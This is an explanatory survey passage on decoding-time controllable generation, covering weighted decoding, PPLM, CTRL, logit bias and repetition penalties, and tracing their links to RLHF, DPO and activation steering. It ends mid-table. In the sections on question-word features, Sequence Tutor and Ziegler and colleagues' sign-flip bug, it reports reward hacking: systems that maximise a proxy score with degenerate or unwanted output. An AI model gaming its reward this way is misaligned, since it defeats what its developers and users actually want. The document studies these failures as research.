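# What decoding-time controllable generation research anticipated about later alignment methods

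## What language models output and how their behaviour is changed

Controllable text generation is research on making a language model write fluent text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a cheerful tone or the absence of insults. Between about 2017 and 2021, much of this research used decoding-time methods, which leave the model's trained weights unchanged and intervene while it produces text. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, later produced several methods that look a lot like this earlier work. Judging how similar they are requires some knowledge of what a language model computes.

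### From prompt to next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next one, a small change early on can alter the rest of the text.

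Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.731 |
| long | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| awful | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0 |

Temperature is a number *T* that divides the logits before the softmax:

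$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperatures below 1 make the most likely token even more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9 that set is "good" and "long" (together 0.910), and with *p* = 0.6 it is "good" alone.

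Cutting off unlikely tokens makes a large difference to what a model writes. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, one of OpenAI's models of that year, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together probable enough to derail the text. Keeping a fixed number of tokens, *k*, works badly because some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next tokens and others only one or two. Nucleus sampling adjusts the size of the set to the context.

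Random sampling can also cause factual errors. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so a sampler will occasionally return the wrong city. Always taking the most probable token avoids this but brings back the repetition. *CTRL* proposes staying close to the most probable token while lowering the scores of tokens already in the text. This is a small example of decoding-time control, since it changes the text without changing the model's weights.

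### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each token. If the three tokens of a text had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had given equal probability to four tokens at every step. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20. Researchers of the period used perplexity as a rough measure of fluency, often computing it with a second model. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), for example, scored text from GPT-2 Large with the bigger GPT-2 XL. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, though text stuck in a loop also gets a low score.

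KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the form that *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, gives for a fine-tuned model and its starting point, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, with the new probabilities as weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the film example, adding 3 to the logit of "good" raises its probability from 0.665 to 0.976, and the divergence is 0.31. Adding 3 to the logit of "awful" raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.665, and the divergence is 1.00, about three times as large, because "awful" was unlikely to begin with.

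Both the older control research and alignment research penalise this quantity to limit how far a model moves from its original behaviour. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applies the penalty at each token so that its changes do not ruin the text. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model's weights on comparisons of responses, applies it during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty both keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate and preserves variety in its output.

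### Where behaviour can be changed

Someone who wants a model to write kinder film reviews can intervene in five places: the training data, the weights, the hidden states, the next-token scores, and the choice among finished texts.

Methods that work on the training data often attach labels to it. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) calls this conditional training. To control how specific a chatbot's replies were, it sorted the training replies into ten buckets by how rare their words were, gave the model the bucket number along with each reply, and then set the number at generation time. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (2017) had already conditioned a smaller network in a similar way. CTRL applied the idea at a larger scale, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text in which a control code such as Wikipedia,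 Horror or Reviews precedes each passage. Given the opening "A knife", CTRL writes a scene with a screaming woman and a spider under the Horror code, and a product review with a rating under Reviews.

Labels of this kind have two drawbacks. The developer must choose them before training, and the model can learn a label only if the training data contains enough examples of it. See and colleagues could not control repetition this way because too few of the training replies were repetitive.

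Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model by training it further on chosen texts. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) points out that it is hard to separate the wanted attribute from the texts' other distinctive features. In *GeDi*, for example, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on film reviews labelled by sentiment. The model controlled sentiment well but tended to turn prompts on other subjects into film reviews.

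Interventions at the remaining places leave the weights unchanged. PPLM slightly adjusts the hidden states during generation, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes layer by layer between the prompt and the logits. Other methods raise or lower the logits before the next token is sampled. The crudest option is to generate several complete texts and keep the one that a classifier scores highest, or to discard drafts until one passes. Discarding drafts this way is called rejection sampling. In principle it gives exactly the desired distribution, but if one draft in a hundred has the attribute, it takes a hundred drafts on average to get one that passes.

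Changing the prompt is another way to change a model's behaviour, and today it is the obvious one. It gave only weak control in 2019, when Keskar and colleagues described prompts as only a rough guide or starting point for the text. GPT-2 continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions, so researchers needed other ways to control its output.

### Why researchers left the weights alone

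Retraining a large language model was too expensive for most researchers. CTRL took about two weeks to train on 256 cores of Google's TPU processors. By 2021 the largest models had 175 billion parameters or more, and Liu and colleagues wrote that even fine-tuning was becoming infeasible for most researchers. By contrast, PPLM's sentiment classifier has about a thousand trainable parameters, and its topic control has none and uses only a list of words. However, several of these decoding-time methods do extra computation for every token they generate. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, still gives the cost of fine-tuning models with tens of billions of parameters as a reason to work at decoding time.

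Access was another obstacle. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface that returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues still steered a version of GPT-3 by changing the probabilities of those 100 tokens. Limited access favours methods that work on scores or finished texts, but not hidden-state methods, which need the model itself.

People also want different things from the same model, and training a separate copy for each makes little sense. Dathathri and colleagues describe their classifiers as control knobs that a user can combine and set to different strengths. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their steering models on only about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and cut toxicity to about the level reached by their strongest competitor. They suggested that others could build such models for their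 own definitions of harmful language.

### The standard tasks

Topic control and sentiment control are recurring tasks in this literature. In topic control, the model has to continue a neutral opening on a given subject. Dathathri and colleagues defined seven topics, each by a list of words. Their best-known opening is "The potato", which the model continues with health research at Johns Hopkins when given the science list. Yang and Klein largely reused this set-up. In sentiment control, the model has to produce positive or negative text, and the harder version starts from a prompt with the opposite sentiment. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment models on film reviews and tested them on prompts from ordinary web pages, to see whether the control would also work on a different kind of text.

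Detoxification matters most for the comparison with alignment, because its aim is to prevent harm. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, had each model write 25 short continuations of every prompt, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. For 52% of these prompts, unmodified GPT-2 wrote at least one continuation that the classifier counted as toxic, so users could get abusive text without asking for it.

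Each of the three tasks controls only one attribute at a time, with a classifier or a word list as a proxy for what people want. Alignment methods aim more broadly for responses that people would prefer overall.

### The alignment methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model's weights. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by people and trained a reward model to predict which of several responses people would prefer. They then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, subject to a KL penalty. People preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same goal and KL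 penalty but trains the language model directly on people's preferences between responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Representation engineering works on a model's hidden states. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) give honesty as an example in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Researchers record the hidden states while the model reads instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, then subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction associated with honesty. They can add this direction to the hidden states during generation, which is called activation steering, or use it to guide a small amount of extra training.

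### Three senses of "anticipated"

Earlier work can anticipate later work in three senses, and the evidence for each is different.

One connection between PPLM (2019) and DPO (2023) is a shared formula. Both start from the base model's probability for a text and multiply it by a factor for how well the text fits the goal. This similarity is mathematical, so it holds whether or not the DPO paper drew on PPLM.

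Earlier research can also match later work by reporting a similar problem. See and colleagues found in 2019 that pushing a chatbot too strongly towards rare words made it produce nonsense, and papers from 2026 still measure how steering affects a model's other abilities. Such a match can be a coincidence too, since pushing any model strongly enough will probably make some of its behaviour worse.

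The strongest form of anticipation is documented influence, where records show that later researchers built on the earlier work. A citation alone doesn't establish this. Ouyang and colleagues cite both PPLM and GeDi, but they say their method follows earlier work on learning from human preferences.

Some alignment methods are at least as old as the decoding-time methods, and the two lines of research overlapped for a time. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, and its use on language models to 2019. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

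### Main works, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* conditions a language model on style. In the same year Ghazvininejad and colleagues describe weighted decoding, which adds feature scores to the log-probabilities of candidate words.
- February 2019: See and colleagues compare conditional training with weighted decoding in conversation.
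- April 2019: Holtzman and colleagues propose nucleus sampling.
- September 2019: Keskar and colleagues release CTRL.
- December 2019: Dathathri and colleagues change hidden states with PPLM.
- September 2020: Krause and colleagues guide a large model with a small one in GeDi.
- December 2020: Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020), in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, sort the field by which of five modules of the generation process a method changes.
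- April 2021: Yang and Klein predict the attribute of the finished text from its beginning in FUDGE.
- May 2021: Liu and colleagues add and subtract the predictions of small models in DExperts.
- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues apply RLHF to GPT-3.
- May 2023: Rafailov and colleagues introduce DPO.
- August 2023: *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes steering vectors from differences in hidden states.
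- October 2023: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, give the wider approach its name.
- August 2024: Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, survey training-stage and inference-stage control together.
- February 2025: Wehner and colleagues survey more than 130 papers on representation engineering.
- February 2026: *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines why steering vectors are unreliable.
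- August 2026: Wang and colleagues survey decoding methods, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adapts steering to each input.
- October 2026: *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a suite of tests for steering methods.
- November 2026: *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) charts steered behaviour against capability.

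## Weighted decoding: adding preferences to word scores

Weighted decoding steers a text by adding a multiple of some feature's value to each candidate word's log-probability. The feature must be one that a program can compute, such as how rare the word is. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) used this rule in *Hafez*, a poetry generator. See and colleagues later tested it on a chatbot, with enough human raters to show where it helps and where it fails.

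### The scoring rule

Both systems used beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts going at once. At each step the program extends every unfinished text with possible next words, scores the results and keeps the best ones. For an input *x* and an unfinished text *y*, the score for adding the word *w* is

$$\text{score}(w, y; x) = \text{score}(y; x) + \log P(w \mid y, x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w; y, x)$$

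The first term is the score of the text so far, and the second is the model's log-probability for the new word. In the last term, each *f* is a feature and each λ is its weight. A positive weight favours words with a high value for that feature, and a negative weight disfavours them.

Suppose someone wants a gloomier review in the earlier example, where "The film was" has an accumulated score of −4. The sentiment feature is +1 for "good", 0 for "long" and −1 for "awful", and its weight is −2.

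| Next word | Score so far | Log-probability | Weight × sentiment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −4 | −0.41 | −2 | −6.41 |
| long | −4 | −1.41 | 0 | −5.41 |
| awful | −4 | −2.41 | +2 | −4.41 |

"Awful" now has the highest score. With a weight of −1, all three words would tie. Adding a number to a log-probability multiplies the probability by *e* raised to that number, so the adjustment here multiplies the probability of "awful" by *e*², about 7.4, and divides that of "good" by the same factor. After normalisation, the two words have swapped probabilities, with 0.665 for "awful" and 0.090 for "good".

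The rule needs no training, and the weight can be arbitrarily large. Its main limitation is that each feature describes a single word, so controlling a property of a whole reply requires a word-level proxy for that property.

### Sliders for a poem

Given a topic, Hafez looks up related words, picks rhyming pairs and finds word sequences that fit the metre and end on those rhymes. A recurrent neural network, the usual kind of language model before transformers, then chooses among the permitted words using the rule above.

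Hafez has eight features: words the user requests or bans, curse words, repetition, alliteration, word length, closeness to the topic, sentiment and concreteness. Most are simple look-ups. The repetition feature, for example, is 1 if the word is already in the poem and 0 otherwise. Requested words get a weight of 5, which multiplies their probability by about 148 before normalisation, and banned words get −5. Users set the other weights with sliders. In a poem about love, setting the sliders for more positive sentiment and more alliteration changed the line "A lonely part of you and me tonight" to "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

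Ghazvininejad and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate a default poem and then at least five versions with other slider settings. In 71% of 62 sessions, the user rated at least one adjusted poem above the default. A second group of 18 people agreed with the original rankings in 72% of cases, so the chosen poems probably were better. But these results don't show whether the sliders helped, because anyone who gets five more tries will often find a better poem by luck.

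They also used the ratings to choose new default weights. For each weight, they fitted a curve that predicted the change in rating from the change in weight, then set the weight at the curve's peak. The new defaults favoured positive, on-topic words and less repetition, and 29 users preferred the resulting poems in 59% of comparisons. This somewhat resembles a reward model, since human ratings train a predictor that is then used to adjust the system. However, Hafez learned only seven numbers this way, each fitted separately.

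### Learned scorers

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, kept the sum but replaced the hand-written features with four trained scorers. The first detects repetition, including near-synonyms. The second checks whether a new sentence contradicts or merely restates an earlier one. The third estimates whether the continuation belongs to its context, and the fourth rates word choice. These scorers rate the text so far instead of a single word, which removes the main limitation of Hafez's features. Most of them were trained on unfinished continuations, a step towards FUDGE's look-ahead. The system also learned the weights by comparing the scores of its own continuations with those of human ones.

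The results were good overall. For continuations of hotel reviews, raters preferred the full system to the same language model without the scorers by 47% to 34%. Testing the scorers one at a time gave a less flattering picture:

| Scorer used alone | Better than the plain model | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50% | 27% |
| Contradiction | 39% | 41% |
| Relevance | 36% | 42% |
| Word choice | 38% | 38% |

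Each scorer improved the quality it was built for, at least slightly, but only the repetition scorer made people like the text more. The smaller differences may be noise, since each comparison used 100 examples, but a text can still score better on a sensible-sounding criterion without being better.

### Four controls for a chatbot

See and colleagues' chatbot was also a recurrent network, trained on 2.5 million Twitter messages with replies and then on conversations between strangers who each played a character from a short description. Without added controls, it repeated itself, gave bland answers and changed the subject for no reason. They tried to control four attributes, keeping each at a fixed setting throughout a conversation, and compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which labels each training reply.

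| Attribute | Feature in weighted decoding | Label in conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Whether the word repeats an earlier word or completes an earlier two-word phrase | Did not work |
| Specificity | How rare the word is, from 0 to 1 | Average rareness of the reply |
| Relatedness | Similarity of the word to the partner's last message | Similarity of the whole reply; the model barely learned it |
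| Question-asking | Whether the word is on a list such as "how", "what" and "?" | Share of replies with a question mark |

The clearest example is a reply to someone who is studying law. The second column below gives the factor by which the rule favours the rarest possible word over the most common one. This factor is *e* raised to the weight.

| Weight on rareness | Factor | Rareness of the reply | Reply |
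|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/148 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 1 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 20 | 18.3% | The same, plus "How long have you been studying?" |
| 7 | 1,097 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | 22,026 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao [...]" |

A weight of 3 gave a better reply than no control. At a weight of 10, the bonus for rare words outweighed nearly everything the language model had learned about which word fits. Conditional training covered a range of rareness from 16.8% to 24.4%, much narrower than that of weighted decoding, and all its replies made sense.

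The relatedness feature failed in a similar way. When asked about going out for coffee, the bot with a weight of 5 said it usually went to Starbucks, but with a weight of 11 it listed drinks.

### How people rated the conversations

See and colleagues then tested 28 versions of the chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each version for six turns and answered questions about the conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The scores below are adjusted for how generous each rater was and have a margin of error of about 0.1.

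| Version | Engaging | Fluent | Makes sense | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 3.04 | 3.36 | 3.68 | 3.35 |
| Beam search, no control | 2.29 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control | 2.82 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Also rare words, weight 4 | 2.96 | 3.45 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Also rare words, weight 6 | 2.91 | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.31 |
| Also rare words, weight 8 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.87 | 1.80 |
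| Also questions (conditional training) | 2.99 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.35 |

Most of the gain came from stopping the bot from repeating itself. Without control, about 47% of its two-word phrases had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with about 5% for people. The further gains from using rarer words and asking more questions were close to the margin of error. The best version was as engaging as a recent chatbot competition's winner, which had trained on about twelve times as much data, but no version came close to seeming human.

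Relatedness control didn't help at any weight. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues expected a weight of 5 to make the bot a better listener, but crowdworkers rated it slightly worse at listening and clearly worse at making sense. People found the bot most engaging when about 66% of its messages contained a question, more than double the rate of roughly 29% for people in the training data. Such a high rate may only suit a task in which strangers have to get to know each other.

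See and colleagues concluded that training a model to satisfy a control is safer than forcing the control during decoding. Their ratings support this only in part. When the two methods used similarly rare words, weighted decoding (weight 4) and conditional training scored nearly the same for engagingness, fluency and making sense. In a separate test against the repetition-controlled bot, raters found weighted decoding more interesting 75.5% of the time and conditional training 56.2%. Weighted decoding did much worse only at strengths that conditional training never reached, so conditional training may be safer partly because it cannot push the control as far.

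### Question words without questions

The question-word feature produced the most instructive failures. A negative weight, meant to reduce questions, could suppress "I'm learning how to knit" because the sentence contains "how". A positive weight could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". These strings satisfy the feature, which counts question words, but they don't show the interest in people that the researchers wanted from the chatbot.

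Features could also work against each other. When conditional training was set to produce a question in every message, the bot asked one only 80% of the time, because the repetition control penalised phrases such as "do you" and "what is" after their first use. See and colleagues raised the rate to 99.5% by applying the repetition control only when choosing among finished replies.

Alignment researchers use the term reward hacking for a similar failure, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Both failures occur because the system optimizes a stand-in that is easier to compute than the real goal but stops matching it when optimized too strongly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens whatever scores well, so the model can learn tricks that nobody foresaw. Weighted decoding, by contrast, involves no learning. Anyone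 who reads the list of question words could predict "What???????", and setting the weight to zero removes the problem.

*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) describes a problem that training can introduce. When the training objective included a repetition penalty, the model learned to avoid the penalty by switching to rare words, which improved its measured score but made the text disjointed.

But reward hacking doesn't require training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to methods such as best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* finished responses. It derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward more strongly must eventually make the results worse, an effect that other researchers have measured for reward models. In this broader sense, the question-word failures look like an early and very crude case. See and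 colleagues found the problem earlier, but they treated the failures as side effects of trying to make small talk more engaging, and there is no sign that they influenced the later work.

### Why one weight does not fit every input

See and colleagues also noticed that the weight at which replies turn into nonsense varies from one input to the next. A fixed weight can be too weak at one word and too strong at the next because a bonus changes the choice of word only if it is larger than the gap in log-probability between the top word and the word receiving the bonus. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.0001. The gap is 9.1, so a bonus of 5 for the rival changes nothing. In a more open context, where the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01, the gap is only 3.0 and the same bonus puts the rival ahead.

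Dathathri and colleagues cited this difficulty and the accompanying loss of fluency when they presented PPLM. They also objected that Hafez could steer towards a topic only by inserting words from a list, and they used weighted decoding as a baseline.

### Logit bias and repetition penalties today

Weighted decoding is still available as a setting in commercial and open-source language models. The simplest example is logit bias. According to OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a reference page for programmers, the user assigns a token a number from −100 to 100, and the system adds it to the token's logit before sampling. This is the scoring rule with a single feature, which is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other token. Values near −1 or 1 slightly lower or raise the token's probability, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should force it.

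The old problem with literal features remains. OpenAI warns in a help page that a model banned from using "pot" may write "saucepan" instead, and that a bias of 5 towards "microwave" may make the model repeat the word too often. Banning "time" takes two entries, because the word with a space before it is a different token. Even then, the model can still write the word with a capital letter or build it from smaller tokens.

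Presence and frequency penalties discourage repetition. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives a formula that subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and a further amount for each time it appeared. The fixed part is the same as Hafez's repetition feature with a negative weight, but the formula is so simple that the match is not evidence of borrowing. The guide suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably reduce quality.

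CTRL introduced a different repetition penalty, which divides positive logits by a number θ and, in today's software, multiplies negative ones by it. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found it in fifteen programs for running language models. Hollows asked a coding model for data in JSON, a format that repeatedly requires the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. With θ at 1.3, the share of valid outputs fell from 97% to 23%. The penalty lowers the scores of required commas as well as pointless repetitions, much as See and colleagues' penalty on repeated phrases made it harder to generate "do you".

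Hollows also found that the same θ has different effects on different models. The penalty depends on which logits are positive, which is arbitrary because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. At θ = 1.3, shifting all the logits up by 5 instead of down by 5 changed between 58% and 96% of the tokens. The same change in shift had no effect on the tokens with a subtractive penalty, the kind that weighted decoding uses.

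Subtractive penalties can fail too. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model whose tokens are single bytes. Presence and frequency penalties did nothing to stop its loops, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties lower all their scores together.

Support for these settings is now uneven. In documentation from the time of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, Microsoft listed logit bias and both penalties as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* notes that some models in that family do accept a presence penalty. Some developers of open-weight models still recommend one. A forum post by PhilippeEiffel in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* quotes the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model card, which recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 when the model answers without a reasoning stage.

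## Reweighting a model by a classifier or a reward

Weighted decoding adjusts one word at a time, so its users don't have to specify a distribution over complete texts. Dathathri and colleagues began the design of PPLM by specifying one, the distribution of the base model's texts given that they have some attribute. They then looked for an approximate way to sample from it. Preference fine-tuning aims at a distribution of the same form, as a few lines of algebra show.

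### Conditioning on an attribute

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the base model writes the text *x*, and let *p*(*a*|*x*) be a classifier's estimate of the probability that *x* has the attribute *a*. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The denominator *p*(*a*) is the share of the base model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

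Suppose a model can write only two film reviews, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a cheerful one with probability 0.1. The classifier gives the cheerful review a probability of 1 of being positive and the plain review 0.37. Multiplying each review's two probabilities gives 0.10 for the cheerful review and 0.33 for the plain one, so the cheerful review's new probability is 0.10/0.43, or 0.23. It appears more than twice as often as before, but the plain review is still more common because it started with a much higher probability and has a fair chance of counting as positive.

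In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues took this formula from a 2017 system that used it to generate images. They point out that translation researchers had long multiplied a language model's probability by a second model's score for how well the translation predicts the original sentence.

### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

RLHF gives each text a reward *r*(*x*). Its goal is the distribution *q* with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty:

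$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets its price. Since *r*(*x*) equals β times the logarithm of *e* to the power *r*(*x*)/β, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(q) = -\beta\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, *Z*, fixes that:

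$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

With this definition the goal becomes

$$J(q) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

*Z* doesn't depend on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best *q* is *p*\*. This is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each text by the exponential of the text's scaled reward.

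In the film example, the plain review has a reward of 0, the cheerful one has a reward of 1, and β is 1.

| Behaviour | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model unchanged | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Always the cheerful review | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

Always writing the cheerful review earns the highest reward, but at this price the divergence costs more than the reward is worth. A lower β makes divergence cheaper and the tilt stronger:

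| β | Factor in favour of the cheerful review | Its probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 | 1.58 |

At β = 1 the result is 0.23, the same as Bayes' rule gave. Adding a constant to every reward changes *Z* but not *p*\*, so rewards of 0 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of −1 and 0, which are the logarithms of the classifier's two probabilities, 0.37 and 1. In general, when the reward is the logarithm of *p*(*a*|*x*) and β is 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the tilted distribution is exactly the conditional one.

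Controllable generation often strengthens the control by raising the classifier's probability to a power ω. This multiplies its logarithm by ω, so it corresponds to β = 1/ω. The match holds for whole texts, but applying the power at each token and renormalising every time generally gives a different distribution, unless the classifier correctly predicts how the unfinished text will turn out.

### Where the KL penalty came from

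PPLM shifts the base model's hidden states in the direction that raises the classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, "left unchecked", this soon produces "adversarial or fooling examples". They borrowed the idea from image recognition, where researchers had found meaningless patterns that a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. The equivalent in text is nonsense that a sentiment classifier rates as glowing praise.

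This is why PPLM applies a KL penalty at each token. The penalty alone was not enough, so PPLM also samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of the modified and unmodified predictions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified one. The full version also discards repetitive drafts.

PPLM's penalty is closely related to the one in RLHF, because the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the texts the new model generates. But PPLM handles it more crudely, taking 3 to 10 small steps at each token with little lookahead beyond the next token, so its texts are not guaranteed to follow the tilted distribution.

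Such a penalty predates PPLM. Three months earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning and subtracted from each reward β times the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. They credit the penalty to Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), whose *Sequence Tutor* improved a recurrent network that wrote melodies.

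Jaques and colleagues started with a network trained on 30,000 songs. Its melodies were dull, with 63% of notes falling in excessively long runs of the same note. They trained it further, rewarding it for following rules from a composition textbook and penalising it for diverging from the original network. Repetition nearly disappeared, and listeners clearly preferred the new melodies. When they trained on the rules alone, the original network gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as it would give notes picked at random from the 38 options.

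*Sequence Tutor* also contains an early version of the tilted distribution. One of its three variants chooses each note with a probability proportional to the original network's probability times the exponential of a learned estimate of future reward. The paper describes reward hacking in a second experiment, in which the system wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. Jaques and colleagues found that it could score well by repeating the letter N or producing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. They trace their method to KL control, a branch of control theory with papers from 2007. PPLM's contribution was to use the KL penalty with a large language model whose weights stay fixed.

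### What Ziegler and colleagues did

Ziegler and colleagues paid people to compare four continuations of a passage from a novel and pick the most "positive and happy" one. They trained a reward model on only 5,000 such comparisons, then fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to score highly on it. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

Here the KL penalty was also part of the task, since labellers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

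A bug showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it finished.

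In a preliminary experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Because they now knew the true reward, they could write down the tilted distribution and estimate the best score any model could reach at a given divergence. They drew many continuations from the unmodified model and reweighted them by the exponential of the reward, using a decoding-time calculation as the benchmark for a trained model. After 2 million training continuations, the trained model still scored well below this benchmark, although longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the unmodified model rarely writes the high-reward texts that get most of the weight.

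Even in this experiment, the target differed slightly from the Bayesian one, because the reward was the classifier's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of log *p*. If the classifier rates two reviews 99% and 99.9% likely to be positive, conditioning on positivity treats them almost equally, but log-odds with β = 1 gives the second about ten times as large a boost. The reward therefore strongly favors making text more positive even when it is already positive enough.

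### PPLM against a model trained with reinforcement learning

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a fine-tuned model that Ziegler and colleagues had released. Both systems had to write positive text from 15 short openings, such as "The chicken" and "The lake", three times per opening. Raters saw one text from each system and judged which was more positive, or answered "both" or "neither".

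| | PPLM | GPT-2 with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
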